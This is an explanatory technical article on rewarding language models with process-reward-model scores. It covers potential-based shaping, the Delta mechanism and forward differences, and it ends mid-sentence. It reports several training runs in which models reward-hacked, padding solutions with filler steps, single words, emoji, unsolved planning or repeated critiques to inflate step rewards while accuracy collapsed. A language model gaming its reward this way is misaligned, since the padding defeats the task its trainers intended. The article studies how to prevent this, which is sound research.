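# Rewarding language models for the change in process-reward-model scores between reasoning steps

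## Reasoning steps, rewards and potentials

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores a partial solution after each step of reasoning. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for them and shifts towards the answers that earned more. The simplest way to use a PRM is to reward the language model with the score of every step it writes. A model can then collect more reward by writing more steps. Since 2024, several methods have instead rewarded the change in score from one step to the next. This idea comes from a 1999 theorem on potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

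### A solution as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats text generation this way, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old state plus that token.

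For a PRM, the action is a whole reasoning step, often one line, rather than a single token. The state is the prefix, which is the question plus the steps written so far. Here $p_0$ is the question alone, $a_t$ is step $t$, and $p_t$ is the prefix after that step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes step-level rewards in terms of tokens: the last token of each step receives the step's reward, and every other token receives zero.

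The next state is the old prefix with the model's new step appended, so transitions are deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy. Each step makes the prefix longer, so a prefix never recurs within a solution. The number of possible prefixes is also enormous, since a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens gives $|V|^H$ texts of length $H$. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model must therefore score texts unlike any in its training data, and that the policy drifts further from that data as training continues.

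Mathematics doesn't define what counts as a step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to put each step on a new line, while *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines. Under either convention, the language model controls the number of steps and can divide the same argument into three steps or thirty.

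The usual reward for mathematics is the success reward, which is sparse because the model receives it only once, at the end of a solution. It is 1 for a verified correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its average over many attempts is the model's success rate. A solution that goes wrong in its ninth step receives the same 0 as one that goes wrong in its first, and a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning receives a 1. If each step had an independent 90% chance of being right, a ten-step solution would succeed about 35% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5% of the time, so almost every attempt at a long problem would receive 0 and the model would learn very little.

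### Process reward models and their labels

PRMs give a score after every step. To train one, researchers need example solutions with a label on each step, and there are two main ways to get the labels.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers then trained a language model as a process reward model (PRM) to predict the label after the last token of each step, and supervised it only up to the first incorrect step. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities. When their best PRM chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a held-out set of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.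 They used the PRM only to choose between finished solutions and deliberately did no reinforcement learning with it, so the result is not evidence about what happens when a model is trained with a PRM's scores as rewards.

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. To label a step, a second language model (the "completer") finishes the solution from that point $N$ times, and a program checks the final answers. The paper has two ways of turning the result into a label:

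- the hard estimate is 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise;
- the soft estimate is the fraction of completions that reach it.

If three of eight completions are correct, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.375. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels from eight completions per step, then used it for reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each step. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned reward given only at the end of the solution, the same model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so rewarding each step accounted for about two points of the gain on each benchmark.

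Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used neither kind of label in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They derived the training signal from the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers placed after each step.

These procedures do not all measure the same thing. A PRM score may mean "this step is correct" or "this prefix is likely to succeed". Gadetsky and colleagues adopt the first meaning and note that other researchers use the second. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the second, defining the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct given the question and the steps so far. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name PRM for models of correctness and call the others value models. They add that anyone who trains on sampled completions is in effect training a value model. Hard labels give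 only a coarse measure of the probability of success, because they record whether at least one completion in $N$ succeeded. With $N = 8$, a prefix from which the completer succeeds a quarter of the time gets a hard label of 1 in about 90% of cases.

The two meanings differ on ordinary steps. A line that restates the question is correct but leaves the chance of success roughly unchanged. A valid manipulation can lead to a dead end, and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a logically correct step need not make a correct final answer more likely.

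Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on human labels, on the verdicts of a large language model acting as judge, and on sampled completions. They tested each on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The average F1 scores (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) were 56.5 for human labels, 46.5 for the judge and 40.1 for sampled completions, although the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of each of the others. The order was reversed when the PRMs chose the best of eight solutions, with scores of 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for the judge and 65.9% for sampled completions. Those gaps are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better than any of the three, at 66.2%. The ProcessBench gap is much larger and indicates that labels from sampled completions are poor evidence of whether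 a given step is right.

On either reading, the score belongs to a prefix, not to an isolated step. This is obvious for success probabilities. For correctness, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that later steps inherit an earlier error, and it is then unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself.

### Return, baseline and advantage

One problem that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers concerns a fraction equal to 2/5. Tripling its numerator and subtracting 7 gives its denominator, and the task is to find the numerator. The table shows a three-step solution, with invented figures for how often the current policy would succeed if it continued from each prefix.

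| Step | Text | Success probability before | Success probability after | Reward | Reward-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | So x = 14 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The return is the sum of all the rewards in the solution, here 1. (In general, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, but Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training sets $\gamma = 1$.) The reward-to-go, $G_t$, is the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end. With only the success reward, it is the same at every step. If the model also received 0.2 for its first step, the return would be 1.2, but the reward-to-go from step 2 would still be 1. This makes sense because nothing written in step 2 can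 affect the reward already given for step 1.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights so that the expected return $J$ rises. In its reward-to-go form it is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid p_{t-1})\right],$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid p_{t-1})$ is the probability that the policy writes step $a_t$ after prefix $p_{t-1}$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The factor $\nabla \log \pi$ points towards weights that make the step more likely, and $G_t$ sets how hard to push. Training estimates this expectation from a limited number of sampled solutions, and the estimate is noisy.

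A baseline reduces the noise. It is a quantity $b(p_{t-1})$, subtracted from $G_t$, that may depend on the prefix but not on the step chosen there. The subtraction has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid p)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid p)\, b(p) = b(p)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid p) = b(p)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

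The usual choice is the value $V(p)$, the policy's expected reward-to-go from prefix $p$, which in the table is the success probability. A correct third step then gets a push of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the success probability was already 0.9, and an incorrect one gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

The advantage of a step is how much better it is than the policy's average step from the same prefix. It is defined as $A(p,a) = Q(p,a) - V(p)$, where $Q(p,a)$ is the expected reward-to-go after writing step $a$ at prefix $p$. In the example, the only reward comes at the end and the step fixes the next prefix, so the advantage is the rise in success probability. Step 2, which sets up and clears the equation, has the largest advantage. A single sampled solution does not show this, because subtracting the baseline from the reward-to-go gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three steps. Step 1 gets the most credit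 only because the later steps went well. Its figure averages out to its advantage of 0.1 only over many completions.

The two dominant algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each prefix, and uses these predictions to estimate advantages. It also clips its objective so that an update gains nothing by moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but has no critic. It samples a group of solutions to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so before the division each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage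 of −0.25. With a success reward, every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one.

### Shaping rewards and the 1999 theorem

Sparse rewards were a problem in reinforcement learning long before language models, and the standard remedy was shaping, which adds rewards for apparent progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward scheme gave the agent a bonus for heading towards the goal, with no penalty for heading away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

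Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a numerical example. An agent on a short track receives a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. If every move to the right also brings a bonus of 3, a move right gives a net reward of 2, while a move left still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it steps right and back, and it does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

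Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the cure in 1999. Assign to each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward, provided the potential is fixed and, when $\gamma = 1$, is zero at the end state. This property is called policy invariance. On Klassen's track, if the potential rises by 3 with each position to the right, a move right still earns 2, but a move left now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, the same as without a bonus.

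The reason is telescoping, the cancellation of intermediate terms when successive differences are added up. For a solution with prefixes $p_0, \ldots, p_T$, the extra rewards come to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(p_t) - \Phi(p_{t-1})\big]
&= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\Phi(p_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\Phi(p_t) \\
&= \gamma^{T}\Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_0) \\
&= -\Phi(p_0) \quad \text{if } \Phi(p_T) = 0.
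\end{aligned}
$$

The total reward from changes in potential depends only on the potential of the bare question, which no choice of steps can change. If the potentials are the success probabilities in the table, but with 0 instead of 1 for the finished solution, the three rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. Any other solution to the question, right or wrong, long or short, would also lose 0.5 in total, so adding these rewards doesn't change how the success reward ranks solutions by return.

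The same holds from any point along the way. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, state the result as $Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return after action $a$ if the agent acts optimally from then on. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. He also notes that the most helpful potential would be the optimal value of each state, or an approximation to it. A PRM that estimates a prefix's chance of success is roughly such an approximation, so its score is an obvious candidate for $\Phi$.

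A language model never returns to an earlier prefix, so it cannot collect rewards by looping through the same states, but it can keep writing steps that earn a reward without bringing it closer to the answer.

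## How raw step scores pay for padding

A PRM usually outputs a probability, so its scores lie between 0 and 1 and even a useless step earns something. If a language model receives the raw score of every step as a reward, its return grows with the number of steps. Pan and colleagues write the objective for step-level rewards as a plain sum over the steps, with no term to offset their number. The success reward arrives only once, however long the solution is. For a solution with $T$ steps, the return is

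$$R = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(p_t) + c\,S,$$

where $r(p_t)$ is the PRM's score for the prefix after step $t$, $S$ is the success reward, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are weights that the researchers choose.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, set $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 5$, so each step adds its raw score to the return and a correct answer adds 5. Suppose that a filler step, such as a line announcing that the solution will continue, scores 0.9. Six filler steps then add 5.4, so a wrong solution with six or more of them earns more than a correct solution with none, if the other steps earn the same.

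The model can collect this reward without giving up correct answers, since the highest return goes to a correct solution with as much filler as the length limit allows. But with 100 filler steps, the success reward is only 5 out of a total of at least 95, and most of the training signal is about length. A baseline doesn't change this. At any prefix, the model can stop and earn nothing more, or write another filler step and earn another 0.9, and the baseline subtracts the same amount from both options.

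### Padding in a training run

The incentive to pad does not ruin every training run. In 2023, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of a Mistral model by rewarding each step with a PRM's score. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using PRM labels made the same way. They had a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, generate 16 answers to each training question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The larger model was also the completer for the hard labels. The PRM and the policy both started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the policy using PPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

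The table gives their results on the MATH test set. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely next token, and sampling accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Measured | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward | end of training | 30.58 | 27.05 |
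| Success reward + outcome model | end of training | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success reward + raw step scores | after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success reward + normalised step scores | after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success reward + normalised step scores | after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

Comparing the raw-score run directly with the success reward puts the raw-score run at a disadvantage, because its figure comes from the first of five epochs. Comparing it with the untrained model is fairer, and the result is worse, since one epoch of training cut the model's greedy accuracy by more than half. Gao and colleagues reported only the early figure because accuracy deteriorated badly in the later epochs.

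Solutions became much longer during the raw-score run and contained more steps. The outcome model serves as a control because it is also learned but scores only the finished solution, so extra steps earn no extra reward. With it, length and step count stayed close to those of the run with the success reward alone.

As the solutions grew, their steps shrank to single words and even emoji. Gao and colleagues show one response to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. Its first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". None contains any mathematics, but they score between 0.93 and 0.98. Near the end, the steps "ready" and "nothing" score 0.12 and 0.13, and an emoji scores 0.20. The return for the whole response is 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so with these weights the response must have had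 at least 142 steps, even if a correct answer added to the return.

The low scores near the end matter as much as the high ones at the start. The PRM rated "nothing" as a poor step, but the rating was still above zero, so writing the step added reward. At 0.13 each, 39 such steps earn more reward than a correct answer.

### Tests on edited solutions

A training run can fail for many reasons, so Gao and colleagues also tested the rewards without any training. They took a correct solution and padded it in three ways:

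- adding nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done" and "Step end";
- repeating a step from the middle;
- repeating the last sentence, which states the answer.

They then compared each padded version's return with the original's. With raw scores, the nonsense steps and the repeated middle step both raised the return greatly, and the gain grew with the amount of padding.

The labelling method helps explain this. If a solution is correct so far, the larger model can still finish it correctly after a filler step such as "Step done" or a repeated step, so that step gets a label of 1. A high score for harmless filler is accurate as an estimate of whether the prefix can still lead to the right answer. It becomes a mistake only when researchers use the score as a reward for the step. Human labels avoid some of this, since Lightman's labellers could mark an unhelpful step as neutral, but a PRM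 that scores only correctness has no basis for giving a true but pointless sentence a low score.

### Length penalties and normalisation

The obvious remedies are to subtract a penalty for each step or to rescale the scores. The next table shows the results for an invented example. An unpadded solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, and a padded version adds ten filler steps that score 0.9 each. Both reach the correct answer, so they get the same success reward, which the table omits.

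| Rule | Honest solution | Padded solution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per step | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 0.05 × step number | 2.2 | 6.95 |
| Length normalisation (sum ÷ number of steps) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Score normalisation (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.1) | 1 | 11 |

Padding increases the reward under every rule. A constant penalty per step removes the incentive only if it is larger than the filler's score. With a penalty of 0.95, filler lowers the total reward, but the honest solution also ends up with a negative reward, −0.35. The model would then do best by writing as few steps as possible, even on problems that need many.

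Gao and colleagues describe their length penalty as constant for each step, although the formula in their appendix multiplies it by the step number. A growing penalty does eventually remove the incentive to pad, but in the example filler still increases the total reward until step 18. The penalty also falls most heavily on the final steps of a long solution without padding. In the tests on edited solutions, nonsense steps and a repeated middle step still received large gains under the length penalty.

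Length normalisation works better because it turns the sum into an average. The step scores can then add at most 1 to the return, which is too little to compensate for losing a success reward of 5. However, an average rises whenever a new step scores above it. Filler is easy to get right, so it can score higher than the difficult steps of a real solution. When Gao and colleagues repeated a solution's last sentence often enough, both length normalisation and the length penalty gave the padded version a higher return than the original. They tested these two remedies only on edited solutions, so the results show that the incentive remains but not how quickly a model would learn to exploit it.

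A full training run tested score normalisation, which subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that steps below the average receive a negative reward. Filler that scores above the average still receives a positive reward each time. Accuracy reached 29.66% after two epochs, close to the result for the success reward alone. It then fell sharply from the third epoch and ended at 12.36%, so normalisation had delayed the failure by about two epochs.

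### The same failure with newer models

Gao's PRM was small and learned from automatic labels, but Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem with a stronger one in *Stop Summation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, and it scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best result that the benchmark's creators had reported. When they used the sum of its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a success reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

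In this case the model padded differently, by writing about how to approach a problem and never solving it. Cheng's PRM gives negative scores to incorrect steps, so attempting a calculation can lose reward, while describing the plan does not. In one nine-step example, the summed rewards made the three planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely. Negative scores for errors therefore don't remove the incentive to pad, and can make padding the safer choice.

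Step rewards have caused problems outside mathematics too. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given text. When an answer is correct, their method gives each sentence of the reasoning a reward of 1 if the text supports it and −1 if it doesn't. A sentence copied from the text would earn 1 even if it didn't help answer the question. They added a penalty based on information gain to reduce reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the intended task.

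These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so they don't establish how often much larger models would fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reach a similar conclusion in their survey of the wider literature. They find that PRMs are often better than outcome models at choosing between solutions, but that this advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better.

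### A scoring fault and an accumulation fault

Two separate faults let a model raise its reward by padding. First, the PRM gives filler a high score. Second, the reward is the sum of the scores, so even small ones add up to a large total. Gao's raw-score run had both faults, but either can cause problems on its own.

The steps that scored 0.12 and 0.13 illustrate the accumulation fault, since the PRM rated them as poor but they still added to the total reward. In a cleaner test, Cheng and colleagues kept the same PRM and policy but replaced the sum with the lowest score in the solution, and training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The PRM was no better at recognising filler, so summing the scores must have caused the early collapse.

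The best evidence for the scoring fault comes from rewards that cannot accumulate. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each whole solution and give it a single mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these marks alone. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. After that, solutions became far longer because the judge gave higher marks to wordy ones. Accuracy fell to 29.6% by about step 600 and to 2.4% within another 100 steps, while the average mark reached its maximum of 1. The final outputs were memorised filler unrelated to the question.

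This collapse depended on wrong solutions getting high marks. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the mark by the success reward, so that wrong solutions got nothing, training did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for the success reward alone. The peak rose to 51.3% when they compared the marks only among correct solutions and added the result to the usual advantage from the success reward.

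Averaging step scores can also reward padding. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a PRM that writes out its reasoning before it judges each step, and it scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, well above Cheng's PRM. In one experiment, 60% of the reward came from the PRM's judgment of the whole solution and 40% from the fraction of steps it marked correct. The model trained on this reward began to split simple operations into many small steps. A problem that it solved in 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 at training step 270, with additions spread over several lines.

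Padding a solution that has one wrong step from 19 steps to 39 raises the fraction of correct steps from 0.947 to 0.974, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. Even this small gain can affect training, because Rahman and colleagues used GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every solution in a group receives the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the fraction of correct steps, and the division turns a tiny difference into a full-sized training signal.

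Repetition can also inflate process rewards outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for similarity to human critiques. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques and its responses became extremely long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition first, a fix that changes the scorer but not how scores are combined.

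Some reward rules instead favour fewer steps. Rahman and colleagues also tried dividing each step's reward by the number of steps and then subtracting the average reward per step, $\mu$. A fully correct solution with $K$ steps gets a total of $1 - K\mu$ before scaling, so when $\mu$ is positive, each extra step lowers the total. The model put its entire solution into one step. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PRM rewards, the model similarly produced either a single long step or empty or nonsensical answers, depending on the PRM.

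Subtracting successive process-reward-model (PRM) scores prevents a language model from accumulating reward through steps that leave the score unchanged. Gao and colleagues introduced their Delta mechanism for this purpose, along with Clip, which caps the scores. If a prefix scores 0.9 both before and after a filler step, the forward difference is 0, and a hundred such steps add no reward. Subtraction doesn't correct a PRM that scores filler too highly. If the PRM raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 because of the filler, the model still receives a reward of 0.1 for writing it.

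## Two ways to subtract successive scores

Potential-based reward shaping uses the forward difference, which rewards a step with the potential after it minus the potential before it, the change the step has just made. Delta, the mechanism of Gao and colleagues, rewards a step with its own score minus the next step's score. The two differences have opposite signs and give the model different information about individual steps.

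### Definitions and signs

For a solution with $T$ steps, Delta pays step $t$ the reward

$$
D_t = \begin{cases}
r(p_t) - r(p_{t+1}) & \text{if } t < T-1, \\
r(p_{T-1}) & \text{if } t = T-1, \\
0 & \text{if } t = T,
\end{cases}
$$

where $r(p_t)$ is the PRM's score for the prefix after step $t$. The last step earns no process reward because Gao and colleagues consider the success reward enough guidance for it. The second-to-last step therefore has no later score to subtract and keeps its own in full. A step's reward depends on what the model writes next, so the trainer can compute it only afterwards. That causes no difficulty in practice, because PPO collects whole solutions before it updates the weights.

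The forward difference, without discounting, is

$$F_t = \Phi(p_t) - \Phi(p_{t-1}).$$

If the potential is the PRM's score, except that a finished solution has potential 0, then $D_t = -F_{t+1}$ for every step but the last. Delta is then the forward difference with its sign reversed and moved one step earlier. For example, if step 5 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, the forward difference gives step 5 a reward of 0.2, while Delta gives step 4 a reward of −0.2.

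Surveys describe Delta loosely. Liu and colleagues write that it uses the difference between adjacent steps "to emphasize incremental progress". That fits the forward difference but not Delta, whose immediate reward is positive when the next score falls. Pan and colleagues write that Delta bounds the change in reward between adjacent steps. It bounds the total reward but not any single change, since a fall in score from 0.9 to 0.1 still produces a reward of 0.8.

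### Totals and reward-to-go

Delta's rewards telescope to the score of the first step:

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t = \big[r(p_1) - r(p_2)\big] + \dots + \big[r(p_{T-2}) - r(p_{T-1})\big] + r(p_{T-1}) = r(p_1).
$$

Gao and colleagues gave process rewards a weight of 1 and success a weight of 5, so the return under Delta can't exceed 6. The response full of emoji and single words received 146.42 under raw scores.

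This also explains why Delta limited the return from nonsense steps and a repeated middle step in Gao and colleagues' test on edited solutions. Padding after the first step can't change the first step's score, so Delta was bound to pass. However, the test compares total returns, and PPO doesn't train a step on the total return.

The forward differences add up to $\Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_0)$, which is $-\Phi(p_0)$ when the terminal potential is zero. If the terminal potential is instead the finished solution's score, the model is rewarded for anything that raises that score.

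PPO trains each step on its reward-to-go, which the same cancellation gives. Under Delta, the process rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $r(p_t)$, or to 0 if $t$ is the last step. Gao and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 1. Including the success reward $S$ with its weight $c$, the reward-to-go is

$$
G_t^{\text{Delta}} = \begin{cases}
r(p_t) + cS & \text{if } t < T, \\
cS & \text{if } t = T.
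\end{cases}
$$

For the forward difference with zero terminal potential, it is

$$
G_t^{\text{forward}} = \Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_{t-1}) + cS = -\Phi(p_{t-1}) + cS.
$$

The two results differ in sign and in which score remains. Delta's process term is the score after the step, so it depends on what the model has just written. The forward difference leaves the potential before the step, which the model can no longer affect, so the term acts as a baseline.

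### A padded solution under three rules

The example is a correct four-step solution with invented scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The forward difference also requires a potential for the question alone, which is set to 0.5, and the finished solution has potential 0. The tables leave out the success reward, which would add 5 to every reward-to-go. The reward-to-go at step 1 is the sum of all the step rewards.

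| Step | Score | Raw: reward-to-go | Delta: reward | Delta: reward-to-go | Forward: reward | Forward: reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.55 | −0.05 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

Now insert three filler steps after the second step, each with a score of 0.95. The real steps keep their scores.

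| Step | Score | Raw: reward-to-go | Delta: reward | Delta: reward-to-go | Forward: reward | Forward: reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5.40 | −0.15 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Filler | 0.95 | 4.60 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.80 |
| Filler | 0.95 | 3.65 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Filler | 0.95 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.95 |
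| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The filler nearly doubles the total under raw scores, from 3.45 to 6.30. The total stays at 0.9 under Delta and at −0.5 under the forward difference.

When the model chooses between filler and the real third step, both choices follow the same prefix, so training compares their reward-to-go directly. Raw scores give 4.60 for filler and 1.75 for the real step. The forward difference gives −0.80 for both. Delta gives 0.95 for filler and 0.85 for the real step, so training pushes the model towards filler even though the total is the same. After one filler step, the model faces the same choice again, and filler still has a 0.1 advantage under delta.

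This consequence follows from Theorem 1, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. With raw scores, setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 would leave each step only its own score. Delta has the same effect on the process scores for every step except the last, but it still counts the success reward in full. A filler step no longer gains from the filler that follows it, though it still gains from its own score.

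The success reward can override this preference. If its weight is 5, a lead of 0.1 in the score adds as much expected reward as a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer. If filler lowers that chance by more than two points, for instance by using up the length limit, the real step gives the model a higher expected reward.

Delta also encourages the model to delay its final step, because that step earns no process reward. In the example, a correct final step has a reward-to-go of 5. Another filler step has 5.95 if the model would still answer correctly afterwards, and a filler step that scores only 0.13 has 5.13. The definition of Delta and Theorem 1 give the last step no process reward, but the gradient formula that Gao and colleagues print after the theorem includes that step's score. Under that formula, the incentive to delay would be weaker, because the final step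 would earn its own score too.

The same property also makes Delta useful. If one candidate next step contains an error and scores 0.2, while another is sound and scores 0.9, Delta gives the sound one a higher reward immediately, before the final answer is checked. The forward difference with zero terminal potential gives both steps the same process term. Delta's reward therefore reflects the PRM's score for each step, including its mistaken scores for filler.

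A third way to stop scores from accumulating is to take their minimum instead of their sum, as Cheng and colleagues do. Every step up to and including the worst one then has a reward-to-go equal to the worst score, and every later step has a reward-to-go of 0. In the example, the worst score is 0.8, at step 2. Filler and the real third step both come after that, so both get 0 and filler has no advantage.

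### The gradient that Delta follows

Delta can favour filler at each choice, even though the total doesn't change, because the policy gradient for a step leaves out rewards from before that step. Normally a step can't affect those earlier rewards. Under Delta, however, the reward for step $t-1$ is $r(p_{t-1}) - r(p_t)$, which depends on step $t$. In the padded solution, the first filler step lowers the reward for step 2 from −0.05 to −0.15. That loss of 0.1 exactly cancels the filler's lead over the real step, but the policy gradient for the filler step doesn't include it.

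Restoring the ignored rewards shows how much this matters. For any step $t$ after the first and before the last, the earlier Delta rewards add up to $r(p_1) - r(p_t)$. Adding the reward-to-go, $r(p_t)$, leaves $r(p_1)$. At the last step, the earlier rewards already add up to $r(p_1)$. From step 2 onwards, the first step's score is part of the past and acts as a baseline, so it has no effect on average. For solutions with at least two steps, the true gradient of the expected return is therefore

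$$
\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(p_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_1 \mid p_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} cS\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid p_{t-1})\right].
$$

In this expression, the PRM affects only the first step. Maximising Delta's total exactly would therefore mean training with the success reward plus a bonus for a good first step. In the gradient that Gao and colleagues derive, every step is also weighted by its own score, but only because the calculation leaves out the earlier rewards.

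So the bounded total and the training signal are different objectives. The bound prevents any response from collecting an enormous return, but it doesn't show that the updates increase the total. The algorithm also matters, because if a trainer added up a solution's Delta rewards and gave every step the sum, as GRPO does with a single reward per solution, the PRM's scores for all steps after the first would cancel out.

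The forward difference avoids this problem. Its reward for step $t$ uses only the potentials before and after that step, so nothing the model writes later can affect it. Ignoring past rewards therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

### Forward differences in later methods

Later work on language models has mostly subtracted in the direction of the 1999 theorem, with different potentials. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a reward model to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong in a way that rules out the correct answer, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps is

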